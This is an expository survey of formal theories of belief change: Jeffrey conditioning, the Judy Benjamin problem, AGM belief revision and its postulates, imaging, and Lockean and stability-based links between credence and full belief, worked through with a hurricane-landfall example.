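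They admit that other assumptions are possible, and that there is more than one way to spread credence "evenly" over a continuous range. The answer can also depend on where the odds come from. Suppose Judy knows that scouts searched two-thirds of the Red Second Company area, would have found her if she had been in the part they searched, and found nobody. Her credence that she is in that area should shrink to a third of its size relative to the others. This produces the 3 to 1 odds in the message, but it also raises her credence that she is in Blue territory to 0.6. If the officer instead got the odds from knowing that patrols in Red territory tend to drift towards headquarters, that credence should stay at 1/2.

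So the message has no single correct effect on her credence in Blue. As in the Monty Hall problem, the effect depends on why she received that message, and she may have no opinions about the officer's sources.

In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. The rule gives the intuitive answer if Judy's new credences are 3/8 for Red headquarters, 1/8 for Red Second Company and 1/2 for Blue. The difficulty is justifying the 1/2 for Blue, which is the number in dispute. The published version (2011) also covers measures of distance that reflect how firmly a person holds different opinions.

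Relative entropy still has defenders. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the answer relative entropy gives, and *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) tries to explain why it makes sense for her credence in Blue to increase.

### Is least change a reason in itself?

It seems sensible not to change an opinion without a reason, but this doesn't settle whether the forecaster should multiply her credences or add to them, since each rule changes them as little as possible by some measure. We prefer multiplying because the phone call didn't favour Panama City over Pensacola, and because news about a car shouldn't affect our opinions about ghosts. These are claims about what the evidence supports, and we can make them without mentioning distance, so least change seems more like a summary of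 such reasons than another reason.

In Judy's case, we can't check the measure against an agreed answer, so we would have to rely more on the idea of least change itself. Van Fraassen saw that the argument from not jumping to conclusions depends on having the right definition of information. Leitgeb and Pettigrew go further and say it would be irrational to avoid going beyond the evidence if going beyond it was certain to improve one's expected accuracy.

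Another question is what the new credences should stay close to. Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, defends updating by maximum entropy, which chooses, from the credences that the evidence permits, those closest to an even spread. This can conflict with conditionalisation, and when it does, Williamson thinks conditionalisation is at fault. Someone who agrees with him will see no special merit in staying close to the old credences.

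One argument for Jeffrey's rule uses relative entropy to measure how well predictions fit observations, rather than how close new credences stay to the prior. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a new proof of a theorem by Bart Jacobs about a system whose internal state produces predictions. Updating that state by Jeffrey's rule reduces the relative entropy between what the system observes and what it predicts, so its predictions fit better.

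## Revising full beliefs: the AGM theory

People also change their full beliefs, often because they learn something that contradicts what they already believe. Suppose the forecaster believes two things:

- The storm hit Panama City.
- If the storm hit Panama City, the port there is closed.

She then learns that the port is open. These three sentences can't all be true, so if she accepts the news she must give up at least one of her old beliefs. Logic doesn't determine which. The storm may have gone somewhere else, or the port may be sturdier than she thought.

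AGM, the theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, sets out how her choices in cases like this should fit together, but it doesn't determine which choice she should make either.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The theory represents a person's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every sentence she believes and everything that follows logically from those sentences. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what a person is committed to believing (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

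A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + E, adds E and removes nothing. The result is Cn(K ∪ {E}), where Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of".
- Contraction, K ÷ E, removes E, along with enough other beliefs that E no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ E, adds E and removes whatever it must to keep the beliefs consistent.

Expansion works well unless E contradicts K. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the forecaster would then believe every sentence in the language.

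The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K ∗ E = (K ÷ ¬E) + E.

To accept that the port is open, the forecaster first stops believing that it is closed, and then adds the news. The Harper identity goes the other way and defines contraction in terms of revision:

K ÷ E = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬E).

To stop believing E, she keeps those of her beliefs that she would still hold if she came to believe the opposite.

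The hard choices all come in the contraction. AGM's method is to find the largest parts of K that don't entail E, select the best of them, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. In the port example, some of these parts contain "the storm hit Panama City" and others contain the conditional about the port. If she selects parts of both kinds, she gives up both beliefs. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by how "entrenched" they are, meaning how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws would usually outrank single facts, so she would probably keep the conditional and conclude that the storm missed Panama City.

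### The eight postulates

AGM requires revision to satisfy eight postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ E = Cn(K ∗ E) | The new beliefs include all their own consequences. |
| Success | E ∈ K ∗ E | She believes the news. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ E ⊆ K + E | She believes nothing beyond what her old beliefs and the news entail. |
| Preservation | If ¬E ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ E | If the news is compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all. |
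| Consistency | If E is consistent, so is K ∗ E | Only contradictory news makes her beliefs contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If E and F are equivalent, K ∗ E = K ∗ F | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (E and F) ⊆ (K ∗ E) + F | See below. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬F ∉ K ∗ E, then (K ∗ E) + F ⊆ K ∗ (E and F) | See below. |

Success requires the agent to treat the news as more reliable than any belief it conflicts with. Inclusion prevents her from adding beliefs that don't follow from the news and what she already believes, though it rules nothing out when the news contradicts her beliefs, because K + E then contains every sentence. Preservation prevents her from dropping beliefs without a reason. Together with closure, these postulates imply that revising by compatible news is the same as expansion.

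The last two postulates extend this idea to news with two parts. If the forecaster hasn't ruled out F after revising by E, then revising by "E and F" should give her the same beliefs as revising by E and then simply adding F. Superexpansion requires that she end up with no beliefs beyond these, and subexpansion requires that she have all of them.

Hans Rott found a more intuitive condition that is equivalent to these two postulates, given the other six. If someone learns "E or F", their new beliefs should be the ones they would have had on learning E, the ones they would have had on learning F, or the beliefs common to both sets.

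### Grove's spheres

In 1988 Adam Grove showed how to picture an AGM revision. Suppose the forecaster believes that the storm hit Florida but has no opinion about which town. She also regards some of the possibilities she has ruled out as more far-fetched than others. We can put the four towns in nested spheres, which Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, compares to an onion:

| Sphere | Towns it contains |
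|---|---|
| First | Panama City, Pensacola |
| Second | Panama City, Pensacola, Mobile |
| Third | Panama City, Pensacola, Mobile, Biloxi |

She believes whatever is true in every possibility in the first sphere. To revise by E, she finds the smallest sphere containing a possibility in which E is true, then believes whatever holds in all the E-possibilities in that sphere.

| News | Smallest sphere it overlaps | What she then believes |
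|---|---|---|
| Not Panama City | First | Pensacola |
| Not Florida | Second | Mobile |
| Biloxi | Third | Biloxi |

The first piece of news is compatible with her beliefs, so she still believes Florida. The other two contradict her beliefs, so she has to look outside the first sphere. If she was certain of Florida, she couldn't get there by conditionalisation, because it can't raise a credence from zero.

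Contraction uses the same spheres. To stop believing that the storm hit Florida, she also treats as possible the nearest alternative, that it hit Mobile. She then believes only that the storm missed Biloxi.

The success postulate holds because she moves to possibilities in which the news is true. Inclusion and preservation hold because news compatible with her beliefs overlaps the first sphere, and she keeps just that overlap. The last two postulates hold because, if F is true in some of the nearest E-possibilities, those possibilities are also the nearest in which both E and F are true.

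### What the representation theorem justifies

Grove proved that every such system of spheres produces a revision operation that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every operation satisfying them comes from some such system. This result, called a representation theorem, shows that the postulates are consistent and that a person who obeys them revises as if she had ranked the possibilities. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved a similar theorem for entrenchment.

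Neither theorem shows that she ought to revise this way. The spheres are only as plausible as the postulates, because the two are equivalent. The postulates also don't determine which ranking she should have. She could put every possibility outside the first sphere into one outer sphere. Any news that contradicted her beliefs would then leave her believing only what the news entails. On learning that the port was open, she would lose even her belief about her own name, and she would still satisfy all eight postulates. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed extra conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the news.

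In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern complain that researchers too often write down postulates, defend each in a sentence or two, and prove a representation theorem. They think a theory must also describe the situation it is meant for, including what it takes for someone to believe something and how far she can trust her observations. The disputes over particular postulates largely support their view.

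### Giving up a belief and getting it back

The most disputed postulate, recovery, concerns contraction:

K ⊆ (K ÷ E) + E.

If a person gives up a belief E and then adds it again, she should regain all her original beliefs. This rule is meant to stop her from giving up more than she needs to. For example, someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to her original beliefs.

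The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to recovery. A reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery implies that she must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although she read this in a novel.

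This happens because belief sets contain so many consequences. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "either Cleopatra had no child, or she had a son". Recovery requires this sentence to remain after the contraction, so once the reader accepts that Cleopatra had a child, it follows that she had a son. In the same way, someone who gives up the beliefs that George is a criminal and a mass murderer, and then learns that he is a shoplifter, must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

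A defender can reply that the example leaves out part of what the reader learned. She found out that her only source was fiction, which gave her a reason to discard everything she had learned from it, including that odd disjunction. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* also argues against the supposed counterexamples but tries to keep some of their insight.

Another response is to replace belief sets with belief bases, which contain only the beliefs a person holds independently, not those she holds merely because they follow from others. If the reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", she must drop both when she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Relearning that Cleopatra had a child then doesn't restore either belief, so recovery fails, which is the right result.

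Avoiding recovery is harder if we keep belief sets. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's "severe withdrawal" does so, but it implies that of any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without giving up the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a plausible alternative.

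This dispute has little effect on revision. When someone revises by E using the Levi identity, she first contracts by ¬E, which may leave behind disjunctions such as "E or X". She then adds E, which entails those disjunctions anyway.

### News that is hard to believe

Success seems to require people to believe whatever they hear. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa, and they land at the same time. She probably won't conclude from one trial that weight makes no difference.

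One reply is that "revising by E" means adjusting one's other beliefs after coming to accept E. Success is then trivially true, but the theory no longer covers the scientist's main problem, which was deciding what to accept. Another reply is that she should revise by something she does accept, such as that these two books landed together. Friedman and Halpern describe a version of the theory in which people's observations are always true and become knowledge. Success is reasonable there, but nobody could revise by E and later by ¬E.

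Other theories drop the postulate. In Makinson's "screened revision", a person has some core beliefs and rejects any news that contradicts them. "Selective revision" lets her accept part of a report. If the forecaster's friend says the storm has hit Chicago, the forecaster might accept only that it has come ashore.

### Compatible news that counts against a belief

Preservation is also open to challenge. Suppose the forecaster believes that the storm hit Florida, and then learns that Mobile's airport has lost power. This is compatible with a landfall in Florida, since airports lose power for many reasons. But it is some evidence that the storm hit Mobile, and it may be enough to make her suspend judgement, which Preservation forbids.

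Eva, Shear and Fitelson explain in *Four Approaches to Supposition* (2022) that such cases can arise whenever a person believes something without being certain of it. News consistent with everything she believes can still lower her confidence in one of those beliefs. If belief required certainty, conditionalising on such news would never remove a belief.

A defender of AGM can say instead that the news was incompatible with her beliefs. In Grove's model, if learning about the power cut would make her give up Florida, then her first sphere contained no possibility with a power cut, so she must already have believed that the airport had power. This reply is consistent with the postulate, but it requires her to have had a belief that she may not seem to have had. Whether the reply works depends on how belief relates to confidence, which the next section discusses.

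### Why a second revision needs more than a belief set

In Huber's example, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. She then hears a forecast of rain for both days and gives up her belief about Wednesday, because it is her least entrenched. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny, so she has to decide whether she misheard the forecast or was wrong to trust forecasts so much. AGM can't settle this, because it uses her entrenchment ranking to determine her new beliefs after the first revision but doesn't provide a new ranking for the second.

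In general, AGM handles a second piece of news F only if F is compatible with what she believes after learning the first, E. In that case, (K ∗ E) ∗ F equals K ∗ (E and F). Otherwise, the eight postulates don't constrain the result at all. A theory of repeated revision has to both start and end with a ranking.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, proposed four more postulates. Each concerns learning E and then F:

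| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F entails E | (K ∗ E) ∗ F = K ∗ F |
| F entails ¬E | (K ∗ E) ∗ F = K ∗ F |
| E ∈ K ∗ F | E ∈ (K ∗ E) ∗ F |
| ¬E ∉ K ∗ F | ¬E ∉ (K ∗ E) ∗ F |

These are easier to understand as rules about the ranking. When a person learns E, the possibilities in which E is true keep their order among themselves, and so do those in which E is false. If a possibility in which E is true ranked above one in which E is false, it must stay above it, and if the two ranked equally, it must not fall below.

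This still leaves a lot open. After learning "not Florida", the forecaster must put Mobile first and keep it ahead of Biloxi, but the postulates don't say whether Biloxi should now come before the Florida towns. Two well-known policies disagree:

| Policy | New ranking after "not Florida" | Belief if she then learns "not Mobile" |
|---|---|---|
| Move every possibility that fits the news to the front | Mobile, then Biloxi, then the Florida towns | Biloxi |
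| Move only the nearest ones to the front | Mobile, then the Florida towns, then Biloxi | Florida |

The second policy looks wrong if she trusts both reports. The reports are compatible and together imply that the storm hit Biloxi, yet she ends up believing that it hit Florida. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher argued in 2007 that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates let people give up beliefs unnecessarily, and added a requirement that people keep beliefs that are independent of the news. Huber thinks they had the right idea, but that their test counts too many beliefs as independent.

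### Stalnaker's coins

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that the second of the four postulates is too strong. In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) discuss his case. Two fair coins lie in two closed boxes. Alice reports that the first coin shows heads, and Bert reports that the second does. Then Carla says that the first coin shows tails, and Dora says that the second does. Carla and Dora are both more reliable than Alice and Bert. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, says that the first coin shows heads.

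It seems you should believe Elmer about the first coin and Dora about the second. But Elmer's report contradicts "both coins show tails", so the postulate requires you to revise as if you had never heard from Carla or Dora. You would then believe that both coins show heads, although nobody has questioned Dora's report.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example leaves out how the reports are related. They model the reports with probabilities. Suppose the witnesses are independent, and the odds that a report is right are 10 to 1 for Alice and Bert, 100 to 1 for Carla and Dora, and 1,000 to 1 for Elmer. Conditionalising on the reports gives:

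| After hearing from | Both heads | First heads, second tails | First tails, second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bert | 82.6% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Carla and Dora | 0.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 82.6% |
| Elmer | 9.0% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

This agrees with Stalnaker. But Carla and Dora might have used the same method, in which case, if one is wrong, the other probably is too. With suitable numbers, Elmer's report then makes "both heads" the most probable, as the postulate requires. Pacuit and colleagues also show that if the chances of error are infinitely small, models of this kind satisfy the original AGM postulates.

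The reply by Pacuit and colleagues defends AGM better than it defends the disputed postulate. In their models, you learn what each witness said. "Carla said tails" doesn't contradict "Elmer said heads", so the postulate, which covers only contradictory information, doesn't apply. They also concede that AGM doesn't determine which facts about the witnesses a model should include. Stalnaker concluded that we can say little of substance about repeated revision without representing where the information came from.

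### News that the world has changed

All the examples so far involve learning more about a fixed situation. In 1992 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished this, which they called "revision", from keeping track of a changing situation, which they called "update".

Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you there is a book on the table, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if someone tells you they have just put a book there, you shouldn't conclude that there is no magazine, since it may have been there already.

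In an update, you ask how each possibility you haven't ruled out would change. If only the book was there, nothing changes, and if only the magazine was there, both are there now. So you believe the book is there and suspend judgement about the magazine. Revision uses one set of spheres around your beliefs as a whole, whereas update finds the nearest possibilities separately for each possibility you started with.

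Update therefore violates preservation, because you had to give up "not both" even though the news about the book was compatible with it. One way to avoid a separate rule is to attach times to beliefs. You still believe that the table didn't hold both things earlier, and the news is about what it holds now.

### Imaging

David Lewis introduced a counterpart of update for credences, called imaging, in 1976. Each possibility in which E is true keeps its credence, and each possibility in which E is false passes all its credence to the nearest one in which E is true:

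c_image(w) = c(w) + Σ c(v),

where w is a possibility in which E is true, and the sum covers each v outside E whose nearest E-possibility is w.

Suppose the forecaster wonders where the storm would have gone if something had kept it away from Panama City. She thinks it would have hit the next town along the coast. This differs from learning that it did not in fact hit Panama City:

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
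|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Conditionalising on "not Panama City" | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Imaging on "not Panama City" | 0% | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Conditionalising and imaging both make minimal changes, but in different senses. Conditionalising preserves the ratios between credences in the possibilities that remain, while imaging moves the credence in each eliminated possibility no further than the closest remaining one.

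Katsuno and Mendelzon thought that conditionalisation was the probabilistic version of revision, and imaging that of update. Eva and colleagues tested this by counting a proposition as accepted when its new credence reaches a threshold, then checking each rule against both sets of postulates. With some further conditions, conditionalisation satisfies all the AGM postulates and imaging satisfies all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's. The opposite pairings fail at any threshold. The book and magazine example shows why imaging can't satisfy the AGM postulates. If you give 50% credence to only the book being there and 50% to only the magazine being there, you are certain that they aren't both there. Imaging on "there is a book" moves the 50% from "only the magazine" to "both", so you lose a belief that was compatible with the new information. Conditionalisation fails Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates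 because its result can't always be built up by changing each possibility separately.

The two rules are still closely related. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (Flaminio, Godo and Rosella, 2025) treats conditionalisation as one of a wider family of imaging rules, which can divide one possibility's credence among several others. If Panama City's 60% goes to the other three towns in proportion to their existing credences, they gain 30, 22.5 and 7.5 points, just as they would by conditionalising.

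## Moving between credence and belief

The forecaster has a credence of 80% that the storm hit Florida, and she may also simply believe that it did. AGM describes how to change beliefs, and conditionalisation describes how to change credences. But a person who has both needs them to fit together, before and after she learns something.

### The Lockean thesis

The simplest proposal is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. It requires a person to believe exactly the propositions in which her credence reaches some threshold t:

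she believes X if and only if c(X) ≥ t.

The threshold has to be above 1/2, or a person could believe both X and its negation. Jackson separates this norm from the claim that a belief just is a high credence. Someone can accept the norm and still think beliefs and credences are different states, because the norm implies only that a person is irrational if the two don't match.

A person's aims may supply a threshold for belief that might otherwise look arbitrary. Suppose she counts a true belief as a gain of 1 and a false belief as a loss of 3. Believing X then has an expected value of c(X) − 3 × (1 − c(X)), which is zero when c(X) is 75% and positive above that. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, also derive thresholds from the value a person places on believing truths and avoiding false beliefs.

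If belief requires a credence of at least 75%, the forecaster believes "Florida" (80%) and "Panama City or Mobile" (75%). These two beliefs entail that the storm hit Panama City, but she is only 60% confident of that, so she doesn't believe it. Her beliefs therefore violate AGM's assumption that beliefs are closed under logical consequence.

### The lottery paradox

Lockean beliefs can also contradict each other. In a case from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Your credence that any given ticket will lose is 99%. If the threshold for belief is 99% or less, you should believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. If the threshold is raised to 99.9%, the same problem arises in a lottery with 1,000 tickets.

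One response is that high credence isn't enough for belief. Jackson reports an example from Lara Buchak that supports this. You leave your phone in a room with Jake and Barbara, and when you return, one of them has stolen it. The only other thing you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 91%, but many philosophers think you shouldn't believe that he did, since you have no evidence about him in particular.

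High credence might still be necessary for belief, but Makinson's preface paradox makes this hard to combine with closure. An author believes every claim in her carefully researched book. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she has a low credence that all the claims are true. Closure requires her to believe whatever follows from her beliefs, so she has to believe that all the claims are true even though she thinks this is improbable.

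Many Lockeans give up closure instead. Foley argued that if we had to avoid every inconsistency we recognise, we could believe little beyond what is certain or close to it. This is a reasonable defence, but defenders of AGM can't simply accept it, because the theory applies only to closed sets of beliefs.

### Two ways to reach the new beliefs

When the forecaster gets some news, she could update her credences first and then see which beliefs they support. Or she could start from her current beliefs and revise those directly. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin say that a way of revising beliefs "tracks" conditionalisation if both methods always give the same result. If B(c) stands for the beliefs that go with credences c, tracking requires

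B(c(· | E)) = B(c) ∗ E.

Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, calls the search for well-behaved rules that satisfy this condition the tracking problem.

The Lockean thesis and AGM don't satisfy this condition together. Consider again the news that Mobile's airport has lost power. A second forecaster is certain that if the storm missed Florida, it cut the power in Mobile. If it hit Florida, the airport might have lost power anyway.

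| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, power out | 30% | 54.5% |
| Florida, power on | 45% | 0% |
| Not Florida, power out | 25% | 45.5% |

Her threshold for belief is 75%. She starts out believing only "Florida" and its consequences, so her beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. If she revises them by AGM, the preservation postulate requires her to keep believing "Florida", because the power cut is compatible with her beliefs. But if she conditionalises first, her credence in "Florida" falls to about 55%, which is below her threshold, so she should suspend judgement.

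The Lockean answer seems better here. The power cut was certain if the storm missed Florida but only 40% likely if it hit, so the cut is evidence that the storm missed. Defenders of AGM could reply, as in the last section, that she must already have believed that the power was on. But she was only 45% confident of that, so this reply requires giving up the Lockean thesis.

Shear and Fitelson prove that Lockean revision always satisfies the success, inclusion and extensionality postulates. Their proof of inclusion uses the fact that an agent's credence in "if E, then X" (understood as "not E, or X") is never lower than her credence in X given E. So if she believes X after learning E, she must already have believed "if E, then X", and could have deduced X from that belief and E. Her beliefs can be inconsistent or fail to be closed under deduction, as the lottery shows, but the conflict over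 preservation arises even when they are consistent and closed.

### The threshold 0.618

A much weaker principle than preservation is that learning something you already believe shouldn't make you disbelieve something else you believed. A Lockean with a low threshold can violate even this. Suppose her threshold is 60%, and she has a credence of 60% in E, 60% in X, and 20% in both together, so she believes E and believes X. When she learns E for certain, her credence in X falls to 20/60, or one third, and her credence in "not X" rises to about 67%. She now believes that X is false.

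Shear and Fitelson work out which thresholds prevent this. If her credences in E and X are both at least t, then

c(X | E) ≥ (2t − 1) / t.

She comes to disbelieve X only if this conditional credence is 1 − t or lower. That is impossible when (2t − 1)/t is greater than 1 − t, which simplifies to t² + t > 1. This holds when t is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. With a threshold that high, she may still lose her belief in X, but she won't come to disbelieve X. If her beliefs are closed, she won't lose the belief either.

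The same number appears when they compare Lockean revision with AGM, in a theorem they credit largely to Jonathan Weisberg. If a person's beliefs are closed and consistent, a threshold t of 0.618 or lower guarantees preservation. The proof starts by noting that she must give each possibility her beliefs leave open a credence above 1 − t, since otherwise she would believe it was false. With a threshold this low, each has a credence above 38%, so there are at most two.

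News compatible with her beliefs can't eliminate every possibility they leave open. If it eliminates none, her credence in what she already believed can't fall. If her beliefs left two possibilities open and the news eliminates one, the other previously had a credence above 1 − t, and everything outside her beliefs had less than 2t − 1 in total. Her new credence in the remaining possibility is therefore above (1 − t)/t, which is at least t when t² + t ≤ 1. Preservation can fail for any higher threshold below 1.

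A Lockean faces a problem at every threshold between 1/2 and 1. If the threshold is above 0.618, she can violate AGM, and if it is 0.618 or lower, learning something she already believes can make her disbelieve something else. Gärdenfors showed that a threshold of exactly 1 avoids both problems, but it lets her believe only what has a credence of 1.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) develops another probability-based account of belief. On this account, learning something you already believe never makes you give up a belief, but learning something merely compatible with your beliefs can.

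### Leitgeb's stability rule

Kelly and Lin proved that AGM revision can't track conditionalisation under any rule for moving from credences to beliefs that meets some plausible minimal conditions. Anyone who wants to have both credences and beliefs must therefore give up part of AGM or accept a weaker connection than tracking.

Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a person's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything she believes, should be stable. A proposition S is stable if her credence in S would stay above some level r after she learned anything compatible with S. If r is 1/2, this means every possibility in S is more probable than all the possibilities outside S combined. Under the stability rule, she believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it.

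In the lottery, the rule with r set to 1/2 doesn't let you believe that any particular ticket will lose. You could rule out even one ticket only if every other ticket were more likely to win, but all the tickets have the same chance.

The rule also gives the same result as AGM for the power cut. "Florida" is stable at the start, because each of its two possibilities has a higher credence than the 25% outside it. After the news, "Florida, power out" has a credence of 54.5%, compared with 45.5% for the alternative, so it is stable too, and the forecaster keeps believing "Florida". The stability rule always satisfies preservation, because a stable proposition is by definition one that survives compatible news.

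But it can make her believe too much. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, discuss a 2026 variation on an example by James Delgrande and others, which works for the four towns:

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| After learning "Florida" | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

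At first the strongest stable proposition is "not Biloxi". After the call, "Panama City" is stable, so she believes it. Her new belief doesn't follow from "not Biloxi" and "Florida", which are also consistent with Pensacola. So the stability rule violates inclusion, while Lockean revision violates preservation.

Leitgeb later weakened the rule to what he calls the Humean thesis. A person's strongest belief must still be stable, but it needn't be the strongest stable proposition. She can then follow AGM and believe only "Florida" after the call. The stable propositions always form a nested series, so they can serve as Grove's spheres, and the beliefs she reaches with them are always stable relative to her new credences.

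The difficulty is that her Lockean threshold may have to move. In the power-cut case, it has to be above 70% and no higher than 75% before the news, but about 55% or less afterwards if she is to keep believing "Florida". Mierzewski observes that it is hard to see why this change would be rational unless we already accept AGM.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

A more serious problem is that stability depends on how we describe the possibilities. With her usual credences of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and r at 1/2, the forecaster believes that the storm hit Panama City. If she distinguishes a morning landfall there from an afternoon one and gives each 30%, neither is more probable than the storm having missed Panama City, which still has 40%. She then believes only that the storm missed Biloxi.

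If she also takes an interest in a lottery with 100 tickets, each possibility has to specify a winning ticket as well as a town, so Panama City splits into 100 possibilities with a credence of 0.6% each. She now has no beliefs about where the storm went, even though the lottery is unrelated to the storm.

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove that this problem isn't limited to the stability rule. If a Lockean's beliefs are closed and leave n possibilities open, her credence in her strongest belief must be above n/(n + 1), which is two thirds for two possibilities and just over 99% for 100.

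They also show that non-trivial closed beliefs require a "step" in a person's credences, which is a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones combined. The forecaster's usual credences have steps at Panama City (60% against 40%) and Mobile (15% against 5%). If her threshold is 60% or lower, her beliefs are closed and she believes "Panama City". If it is above 60% and no higher than 85%, her beliefs aren't closed. If it is above 85% and no higher than 95%, they are closed and she believes "not Biloxi". If it is above 95%, she has no beliefs about where the storm landed.

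Flaminio and colleagues (2026) show that closed Lockean belief sets correspond exactly to the propositions that are stable with r = 1/2. A Lockean who insists on closure is therefore committed to Leitgeb's stability requirement, which depends on how she divides the possibilities.

Leitgeb holds that what a person believes depends partly on which distinctions matter in her context. This dependence seems acceptable when the distinction is between morning and afternoon landfalls, but less so in the lottery case.

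### What it takes to track conditionalisation

We can easily find a way of revising beliefs that tracks conditionalisation by defining a person's revised beliefs as whatever our chosen rule yields from her credences after she conditionalises. A more interesting question is whether we can describe these revisions without mentioning credences.

Mierzewski gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a pattern of revisions to come from the stability rule. Some of these patterns can't come from any ranking of possibilities like Grove's. For example, suppose someone gives 30% each to Panama City and Mobile and 20% each to Pensacola and Biloxi. If she learns "Florida", she will believe "Panama City", and if she learns "not Florida", she will believe "Mobile". Either way she will believe "Panama City or Mobile", but she doesn't believe it now, because each of those towns has only 30%, less than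 the 40% that the other two have together. With a ranking, she would already believe anything she would believe in both cases.

Mierzewski's conditions resemble axioms that measurement theorists use to test whether an ordering could come from probabilities. He accepts that the conditions implicitly encode some facts about probability, so beliefs revised according to them don't seem fully independent of credences.

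An earlier result of his is more favourable to AGM. We start with a person's ranking of the possibilities and choose the most evenly spread credences that would produce it under the stability rule. If we conditionalise these credences on the news and apply the stability rule again, the result is always an AGM revision. In the earlier example, the forecaster came to believe "Panama City" because she had given it twice the credence of Pensacola. If she had given equal credence to the three towns in the first sphere, learning "Florida" would have left her undecided between the two Florida towns. AGM therefore suits someone who has a ranking but no finer opinions, whereas the forecaster has finer opinions and would be ignoring them if she followed AGM.

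### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Lin and Kelly reject both AGM and the stability rule. Under their own rule, a person rules out a possibility if another is sufficiently more probable, and believes that the truth is among those that remain.

If "sufficiently" means more than 3.5 times, the forecaster with the usual credences rules out Mobile, since Panama City is 4 times as probable. She also rules out Biloxi, but not Pensacola, so she believes "Florida". Now she learns that the storm missed Panama City:

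| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| After the news | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Does she rule it out afterwards? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Mobile is a serious possibility again, because she had ruled it out only by comparing it with Panama City. She therefore gives up her belief that the storm hit Florida, although the news was compatible with it. Under AGM, she would have kept that belief and concluded that the storm hit Pensacola. The odds rule violates preservation, which seems right because her credence in Florida has fallen from 80% to 50%.

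The rule tracks conditionalisation because conditionalising doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities. She can therefore revise her beliefs by remembering which possibilities were more than 3.5 times as probable as which others, and applying those comparisons to the possibilities that remain after the news. Her beliefs also stay consistent and closed.

But she may end up believing something very improbable. Shear and Fitelson note that the rule sets no minimum credence for belief and that its results depend on the partition. Suppose she has a credence of 4% that one suspect committed a burglary, and 1% for each of 96 others. The first is 4 times as probable as any other, so under the rule she believes that he did it. If she groups the other 96 together as "someone else", she no longer believes this.

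### Giving the news less than certainty

A Lockean can believe some news without being certain of it. John Cantwell and Hans Rott therefore prefer to revise beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning, which lets a person raise her credence in the news just enough to believe it. She can later withdraw the belief by lowering her credence again. Inclusion, preservation and recovery can all fail under this approach, but they think this is a reason to reject those principles rather than their account.

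Flaminio and colleagues (2025) use a similar method. If the person already believes the news, her credences don't change. Otherwise, she uses Jeffrey's rule to raise her credence in it exactly to the threshold.

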